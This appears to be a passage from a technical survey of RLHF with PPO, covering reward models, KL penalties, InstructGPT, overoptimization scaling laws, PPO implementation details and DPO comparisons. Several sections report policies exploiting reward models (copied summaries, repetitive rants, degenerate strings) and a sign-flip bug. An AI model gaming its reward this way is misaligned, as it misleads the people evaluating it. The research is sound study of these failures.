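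The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeler will choose the first response. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 73%. If the labeler chose the first response, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap between the scores. Repeated updates of this kind eventually reverse their order. Ziegler and colleagues' four-way version gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, which reduces to the same formula for two options.

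Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, did the same with answers written by labelers.

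For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which saved reading time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also required less computation because the network processed each response only once.

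The labels were noisy, with two InstructGPT labelers agreeing about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 70%. On ordinary responses, the reward model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. However, PPO searches for responses with unusually high scores, and accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of accuracy on those.

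### Positive continuations and copied summaries

The style tasks needed little data. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies with 5,000 human choices, and labelers preferred the policies' continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The researchers also trained a policy using an existing classifier of positive and negative product reviews as the reward. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier 77% of the time.

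Summarization used 60,000 labeler choices, and the results were harder to interpret because the trained policy mostly copied. On Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in its summaries were copied from the source, and on news articles 98% were. Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But simply copying the first three sentences of the source did slightly better than the policy, winning 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles.

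Copying had an advantage, because copied sentences are usually true to the source. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the copying policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that labelers had judged accuracy by looking for copying, which is easy to check. If so, PPO and the reward model had worked as intended, and the problem was in the labelers' judgments.

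A programming error during the same project showed that PPO will optimize a reward even when it is the opposite of what the researchers intended. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so PPO trained the policy to write the text that people would rate lowest. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the change also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that labelers should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can halt production.

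### One score becomes a reward for every token

The reward model scores only complete responses, while PPO needs a reward at every token. The 2019 project and its successors filled the gap with a KL penalty. If the response ends at position $T$, the reward at position $t$ is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}R_\psi(x,y)&\text{if }t=T,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

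where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ratio is 2, its natural logarithm is 0.69, and the token's reward is −0.07.

A token that the policy has made less likely than the reference model earns a small bonus instead. The table follows a response of three tokens that ends with a score of 0.8:

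| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| KL term | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Score from the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reward | −0.07 | +0.02 | 0.76 |
| Return from this token onward | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The penalty still lowers the reward on average. If the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty subtracts 0.07 from the reward for the first token and adds 0.06 for the second. The policy chooses the first token more often, so the expected deduction is 0.02, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence at that prefix.

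Adding up the rewards over the whole response gives $R_\psi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is how the papers write the objective. Because the penalty is split by token, PPO receives each part of it at the token where it arose. The score is not split this way, so the value model is still needed to assign credit for it. The value model now predicts the final score minus the penalties still to come, instead of the score alone.

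In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the penalty kept the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had learned to judge. In the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the training relied on the penalty for the rest of the goal, which was to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained against the product-review classifier, the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier evidently scored as very positive.

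They also derived which policy the penalized objective favours:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. In a test with a known reward, PPO was still far from this optimum after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

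### Limits on one update and on total drift

Clipping limits how much the policy changes relative to the version that generated the current batch, and that version is replaced every round. The KL penalty limits total drift because it compares the policy with a reference model that stays fixed.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 10% and each round raises it by a fifth, the most that clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ encourages. After ten rounds, its probability is 62%, though no round has gone outside the clipping range. The KL penalty grows throughout and, with $\beta=0.1$, reaches 0.18 for this token. InstructGPT's training ran for 500 rounds, so clipping alone could have let the policy drift very far.

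The penalty is a price, and a high enough score can outweigh it. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient after every batch to hold the KL divergence near a chosen target:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\Big(1+0.1\cdot\operatorname{clip}\Big(\tfrac{\text{KL}-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\Big).$$

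The weight of the KL penalty rises by up to 2% per batch when the policy's divergence from the original model is above the target, and falls when it is below. The target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms.

### Better summaries from closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries and changed how they collected the labels. The 2019 project had gathered labels continuously while the policy trained, which made quality hard to monitor. This time the team collected them in large batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly compared their choices with the researchers'. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

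Using 64,832 comparisons, the team trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for those of a model ten times that size trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They preferred the larger policy's summaries about 70% of the time, partly because they were longer. After a statistical correction for length, the figure fell to about 65%. Both policies copied much less than the 2019 ones.

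Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with supervised fine-tuning was not quite fair. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The human feedback took thousands of hours of paid labeling, and the same effort put into writing excellent example summaries might have narrowed the gap. PPO also required a lot of computing. Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of chip that runs such models).

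### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything that customers asked of OpenAI's models, including writing stories, answering questions and brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, starting from GPT-3. They first fine-tuned on labelers' demonstrations, then trained a reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts without demonstrations or rankings.

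Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Labelers also preferred the largest InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which is a better measure of the effect of the later training.

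PPO for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. PPO used about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but under 2% of the amount used to train GPT-3 originally. That small share may be one reason OpenAI could accept PPO's overhead in 2022.

The training also did some damage. After PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by mixing in the original training task, predicting the next token of ordinary text. They added a second term to the objective,

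$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's training data and the weight $\kappa$ was 27.8. For every response that the policy wrote, the training also used eight such passages. This reduced the losses on all the tests and hardly affected labelers' preferences, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

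A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests used in this experiment. A likely explanation is that the penalty measures drift only in the text that the policy writes in answer to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect skills that those prompts seldom require.

### Where the value model starts

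The three OpenAI projects initialized their value models in different ways. In 2019, the policy and the value model shared one network, which began as the pretrained language model. Stiennon and colleagues found that separate networks reached clearly higher rewards. With a shared network, early updates to improve the value predictions could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Using separate networks took more memory, but it let them initialize the value model as a copy of the reward model.

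A copy of the reward model is a sensible starting point for the value model because it can already score a response's quality. But the reward model was trained only on finished responses, so the copy must learn to score unfinished ones during PPO training.

InstructGPT's value model also started as a copy of the reward model. Both had 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the policy, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its value model. Ouyang and colleagues had tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a value model. Using reward and value models of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Later studies found that implementation details like these strongly affect how well PPO works.

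### Weekly feedback at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless. Some workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The three sets of comparisons used replies from the initial models, replies that had scored best among several samples, and replies from models already trained with PPO, which the team updated about once a week.

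Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Reward models trained on both kinds of data did well on both, particularly the larger ones. In a test against professional writers, workers preferred the final model's replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues cautioned that this result probably doesn't represent performance on real-world tasks.

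Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text, and it reached a more favorable conclusion than OpenAI about side effects. After RLHF, its small models did worse on standard tests, but its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples and about the same when it did. InstructGPT had losses even at 175 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent them. The two teams used different tests and training data, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

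### When a higher score means a worse response

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when PPO optimizes a reward model's score too far. They trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries at first improved, as the reward model predicted. With even weaker penalties, the predicted quality kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the summaries the reward model rated highest were the ones labelers liked least.

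The most extreme policy, about 250 nats from the reference model, summarized nearly every post as the same kind of rant. Its summary of a post about a tenant's broken fridge described a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" the repair, and most of its summaries ended with a misspelled plea for help. They still conveyed the rough content of the posts. This reward model gave them high scores, although no reader would have called them good summaries.

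Researchers call this overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 paper, defines it as the range in which raising the measured reward strictly lowers the true one. The cause is a selection effect. Every reward model scores some responses too high and some too low. Because PPO raises the probability of whatever scores best, it favours overrated responses as well as good ones. Once the policy has found most of the real improvements, producing overrated responses is the main way left to raise the score. Fresh sampling contributes to the problem because the policy keeps producing new kinds of text, which exposes errors in the reward model that no fixed dataset would have revealed.

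Overoptimization is expensive to study with human labelers because precise measurements require a large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how much the policies had actually improved.

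They plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before optimization. For a small change in the policy's parameters, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the reward should rise linearly with $d$. Bai and colleagues had observed this linear relationship during much of their training.

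The line bends as optimization continues. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level, with

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gain, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly it disappears. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ in the first formula, the gold score has risen by 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. The gain peaks at 1.79 around 20 nats, falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and reaches zero near 148. In general, this formula peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

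The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so the researchers could predict the gold score that a policy would reach. Larger policies started out better and gained less from the optimization. Their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar, so in this experiment the larger policies were no quicker to exploit the proxy.

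The gold model makes the measurements precise, but its labels are consistent and, by definition, correct. The experiment therefore captures errors that arise in learning from labels, but not errors in the labels themselves, such as those caused by a labeler's habit of rewarding copied sentences.

### Remedies and their limits

The KL penalty is the most common protection. It keeps the policy near text that the reward model has learned to score, but it penalizes a real improvement as much as an exploited error at the same distance. Distances also aren't directly comparable between methods. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling at equal average reward and found summaries of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the reference model.

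In practice the penalty can also be weak. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, so one extra point of reward could offset the penalty for 50 nats of drift. A one-point lead corresponds to only a 73% predicted chance that labelers would choose the better response. At the theoretical optimum, that lead would multiply the response's relative probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The training must have stopped far short of that optimum, which suggests that its limited length prevented much of the drift that people credit the penalty with preventing.

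Stopping early can itself be a remedy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given distance without measurably raising the gold score, so in their runs it had much the same effect as stopping sooner. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score that PPO maximizes doesn't show when the gold score has peaked.

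A second reward model can serve as a check on the one PPO optimizes. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them for PPO. The two models' average scores agreed until PPO had used about 150,000 samples. After that, the model that PPO was optimizing gave higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimization than smaller ones.

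An ensemble uses the same idea during training. It scores each response with several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree, for instance by using the lowest score. Suppose three models give one response 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 3.5, 2.5 and 0.3. The second has the higher average, but its high scores may be errors, and using the lowest score ranks the first higher. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for scoring, and it only helps with errors that the models don't share. Stiennon and colleagues' results include an error that two reward models shared. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the two reward models did so only 64% and 66% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both models were close to the human figure of 89%. The two models were trained on the same labels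 and had learned the same bias towards length, which an ensemble of them would have kept.

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current text and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues compared two summarization policies trained with the same number of labels, one with labels collected throughout training and the other with labels only on the original model's text. People preferred the first policy's summaries about 65% of the time, although differences between individual runs may explain part of this. Collecting labels throughout training made no difference on the simpler style tasks. Bai and colleagues reported that weekly updates considerably improved their models, and they confirmed the benefit in an experiment with a fixed amount of data.

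New labels can correct a reward model's errors in predicting people's judgments, but not flaws in the judgments themselves. The summarization policy that copied whole sentences received fresh labels throughout its training, and labelers kept favoring the copying. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, evasive answers to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their instruction to labelers to reward expressions of uncertainty. A program that checks answers doesn't depend on human taste in this way, but a policy can exploit gaps in the program's checks.

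It is also unclear how much data is enough. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data, but found no pattern in the coefficients as clean as the one for model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* returned to the question in September 2026 and still described accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. The paper also cites evidence from 2024 that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

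## 2023–2024: making PPO work, and testing whether fresh samples are worth their cost

When researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic tried to train their own models with PPO, their runs often failed. PPO used four networks together and got only one score per response, and small changes in the settings could ruin a run. Some researchers worked out which implementation choices made PPO reliable. Others stopped sampling new responses and trained on stored comparisons, which raised the question of whether PPO's fresh samples were worth generating.

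### High scores can hide a failing run

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with a basic version of PPO. The reward rose and the training losses stabilized, as in a healthy run, but human and GPT-4 judges found that higher rewards did not mean better responses. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated.

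Three other measurements gave better warning. The KL divergence from the reference model changed sharply, the responses grew longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a low value means the policy assigns high probability to the text it writes. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching these quantities instead of the reward.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, ran into the same problem while reproducing OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from their best policy, which had 6.9 billion parameters, to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the runs with 1 billion parameters drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. Both earned higher rewards than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5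 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

The reward model is the likely cause. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the two larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. However, a reward model's accuracy doesn't always predict how well PPO will work with it. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO worked poorly with the 200-step version.

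### Normalizing rewards and advantages

A batch with unusually high or low scores can produce an unusually large update. One remedy is to subtract the mean from the rewards, divide by their standard deviation and clip the result:

$$\tilde R=\operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},-\delta,\delta\Big).$$

Normalization turns scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With $\delta=0.8$, clipping then changes the two outer values to −0.8 and 0.8. Advantage normalization applies the same calculation to the token advantages in each small batch.

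In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, normalizing and clipping the rewards made training more stable, as did tightly limiting the advantages. But some settings only delayed the collapse. With $\delta=0.3$, the run looked stable for a while, but the warning signs kept growing. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation, without centring or clipping them, made no visible difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found that this kind of scaling mattered for simulated robots.

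Zheng and colleagues found that changing the range within which PPO clips the probability ratio had little effect on the language model. Clipping also stabilized training less well than the KL penalty, which they considered critical for long runs. This evidence comes from one model and one family of tasks, but it suggests that total drift from the starting model was a bigger danger there than the size of any single update.

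How much these details matter also depends on the task. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, added three changes to a basic PPO one after another. They normalized the advantages, enlarged the batch from 64 responses, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy by a moving average. They used a 34-billion-parameter model for programming problems and a 7-billion-parameter model for chat:

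| | Introductory programming problems solved within five attempts | Chat score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 0.718 |

Basic PPO was nearly good enough for chat, but it made the coding model much worse. A research group that tried only basic PPO on code could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

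Normalizing rewards can also have an unexpected effect on output length. When Huang and colleagues divided the rewards by their standard deviation, the policy wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated them lower. But it gave similar ratings to summaries of equal length from training with and without this step, so normalization had mainly affected length.

### Knowing where a response ends

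Programmers add filler tokens to the shorter responses in a batch so that all have the same length, and they commonly reuse the end-of-text token as filler. Training code ignores filler, so it then also ignores the token that marks the real end of a response, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate token for filler.

The score also depends on how a response ends. Their reward model was trained only on its output at the end-of-text token, so its outputs at other tokens mean little. For one summary, it output −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A response that reaches the 53-token limit without an end-of-text token has no meaningful score. The researchers gave such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish within the limit.

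They also switched off dropout. Its randomness makes two passes over the same text give different token probabilities, so the probability ratio differs from 1 even before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

### Starting and clipping the value model

Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in initializing the value model as a copy of the reward model. In the summary above, this copy would predict −4.87 at the first token of a response that scores 0.65 when complete. Ignoring the KL penalty and normalization, the first token's advantage at $\lambda=1$ would be 5.52, almost entirely because of the bad prediction. Training gradually corrects the value model's predictions.

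Zheng and colleagues compared this with starting from the supervised fine-tuned model plus a randomly initialized output layer, and got similar results. Training the value model for a while before the first policy update made early training steadier. This step became more important once responses grew longer.

The evidence on value clipping, which limits how far the value predictions move in one round, is less clear. Huang and colleagues used it with a range of 0.2. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PPO converged with value clipping and simple reward scaling, but also without value clipping when rewards and advantages were normalized and clipped. Mixing these measures could cause conflicts, yet their recommended recipe, PPO-max, combines value clipping with normalized rewards, a KL penalty and a pretrained value model.

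PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, human judges preferred the resulting policy 62% of the time and the supervised fine-tuned model 5%, and the rest were ties. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues say they prioritized stability over the best final performance, so these results show that PPO could be made dependable at this size but don't show how well it could perform.

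### Learning from stored comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023. It needs no sampling during training, no separate reward model and no value model. The method starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. Xu and colleagues show how to solve that formula for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C(x).$$

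The term $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model's training loss uses only such differences. Replacing the rewards in that loss with the expression above, and the ideal policy with the one in training, gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big],$$

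where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the policy doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.

The argument for DPO is that it targets the same ideal policy as PPO with a much simpler training setup. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that DPO avoids the noise of estimating a reward from single samples and can learn from any model's responses. But it also notes that no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward.

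The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses compare. Suppose the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the other from 10% to 0.5%. The loss improves, but the policy now gives 14.5 percentage points more probability to responses that nobody compared. Xu and colleagues construct an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model never generates the third, and the data contain only a comparison of the first two. A policy that generates the third answer 90% of the time and never generates the second still minimizes the DPO loss. PPO's KL penalty would be infinite for that policy. Real language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the penalty discourages this shift without ruling it out.

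Their more general theorem shows that any policy PPO could reach by fully optimizing a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the other policies that minimize it. Training without a separate reward model therefore does not let DPO avoid the errors such a model would make.

### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues tested PPO and DPO on chat, safety and programming. They also tested an iterative version of DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of software tests labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs.

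| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems from the same collection | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
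| CodeContests, a harder set | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO did moderately better than DPO in chat, where GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, with 28% ties. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful. The difference on code was large. After one pass of DPO training on stored correct and incorrect programs, the model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved none of the problems.

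The programming figures come from models with 34 billion parameters, and PPO's lead depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, the model trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved after supervised fine-tuning. PPO's reward on code came from running tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well PPO works with a learned reward model.

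PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once, which makes such results hard to explain. PPO samples fresh responses during training, but it also uses a separate reward model, a different loss and prompts that need no labelled responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) therefore examined reward model quality and the choice of training prompts separately. Measuring the effect of sampling alone requires holding everything else fixed.

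### Changing only the source of the samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their main comparison used the same loss for both, IPO, which is similar to DPO's. The offline runs trained on a fixed set of response pairs. In the online runs, the current policy generated each pair and a preference model chose the better response. The preference model was trained on the same fixed set, so the online runs used no additional human judgments.

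As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, a "gold" model stood in for people. It had 11 billion parameters, while the policies and the preference model had 770 million. On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The online runs generally did better at the same KL divergence, and they reached a higher peak on every dataset. Their lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. They led even though the offline method was better tuned, since the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for the online method.

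They then tested possible causes. One was that an online run sees a wider range of responses, so they saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. This barely improved performance, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, so the remaining difference came from when the policy saw each pair. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can be slightly out of date.

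The stored responses might also have been too poor. To test this, the researchers had a fully trained online policy write new pairs, labelled them with the gold model and trained offline on them. The result was only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning. Data from a policy close to the one about to be trained did help. Larger policies and a different kind of loss did not remove the gap.

These experiments don't include PPO, and the models are small by current standards. But they give the cleanest evidence from this period that sampling from the current policy is valuable in its own right.

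### Why fresh samples help

One explanation is coverage, meaning that a policy's own samples include its mistakes, which a stored dataset may lack. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, a model trained with DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time when training started from a model that had never seen that kind of data. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses first, which brought its writing closer to the stored pairs, raised this to 71.8%. Coverage cannot be the full explanation, though, because Tang and colleagues' shuffled data contained all the mistakes from the online run.

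Their result suggests a second explanation, that a negative example is most useful while the policy still makes the mistake. If a policy has almost stopped writing some bad response, lowering its probability further changes nothing a user would see. Meanwhile, the policy may have developed a new fault that no stored pair contains. Fresh samples let the update target what the policy currently does wrong. The safety experiments fit this explanation. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO on the stored pairs reached 71.8% safe responses, while DPO on the model's own newly labelled responses reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. The new labels came from a reward model, however, so the improvement may not come entirely from using fresh text.

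*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which sampling changes the result of training. The policy has one parameter, which can range from −4 to 4. Offline DPO moves it to a value between 0 and 2, while DPO on the policy's own samples moves it to 4 and earns a higher true reward. Optimizing the policy against a learned reward model does no better than offline DPO here, so the benefit comes from the sampling rather than from having a reward model.

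A third explanation is that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. The same comparisons might be enough to train a good reward model but too few to train a good policy directly. Sampling would then let the policy improve by having the reward model score its responses. Some measurements support the first half of this argument. Tang and colleagues found that separate preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies used as judges peaked at around 70%. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models judged new summaries more accurately than DPO-trained models at all three model sizes.

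DPO's formula may explain why. A reward model can adjust its last layer to raise a score by one point, but with $\beta=0.1$, a DPO policy has to change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to represent the same difference.

It is less certain that better judging leads to better writing. Among Tang and colleagues' offline runs, the policies that judged the stored pairs more accurately did not write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses, though they judged fewer than half of those pairs correctly. Training a policy to judge therefore appears to be a poor way to make it write well, but these results don't show how much a separate, more accurate judge contributes.

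### Less forgetting

Work from 2025 and 2026 found that on-policy training, which uses text from the current policy or one very close to it, also tends to preserve skills that the training does not target.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and robot models. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' old abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. On-policy training tended to find solutions close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could move arbitrarily far from it.

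Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, which the original model writes 30% and 1% of the time. Sampling produces the first far more often, so reinforcement learning mostly reinforces that one. A policy that always writes it is 1.2 nats from the original. If the example data contain the second answer, supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy towards always writing that one, which would put it 4.6 nats from the original.

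*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, across several models and tasks. It used GRPO for reinforcement learning, which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, so the reduction in forgetting does not require a value model.

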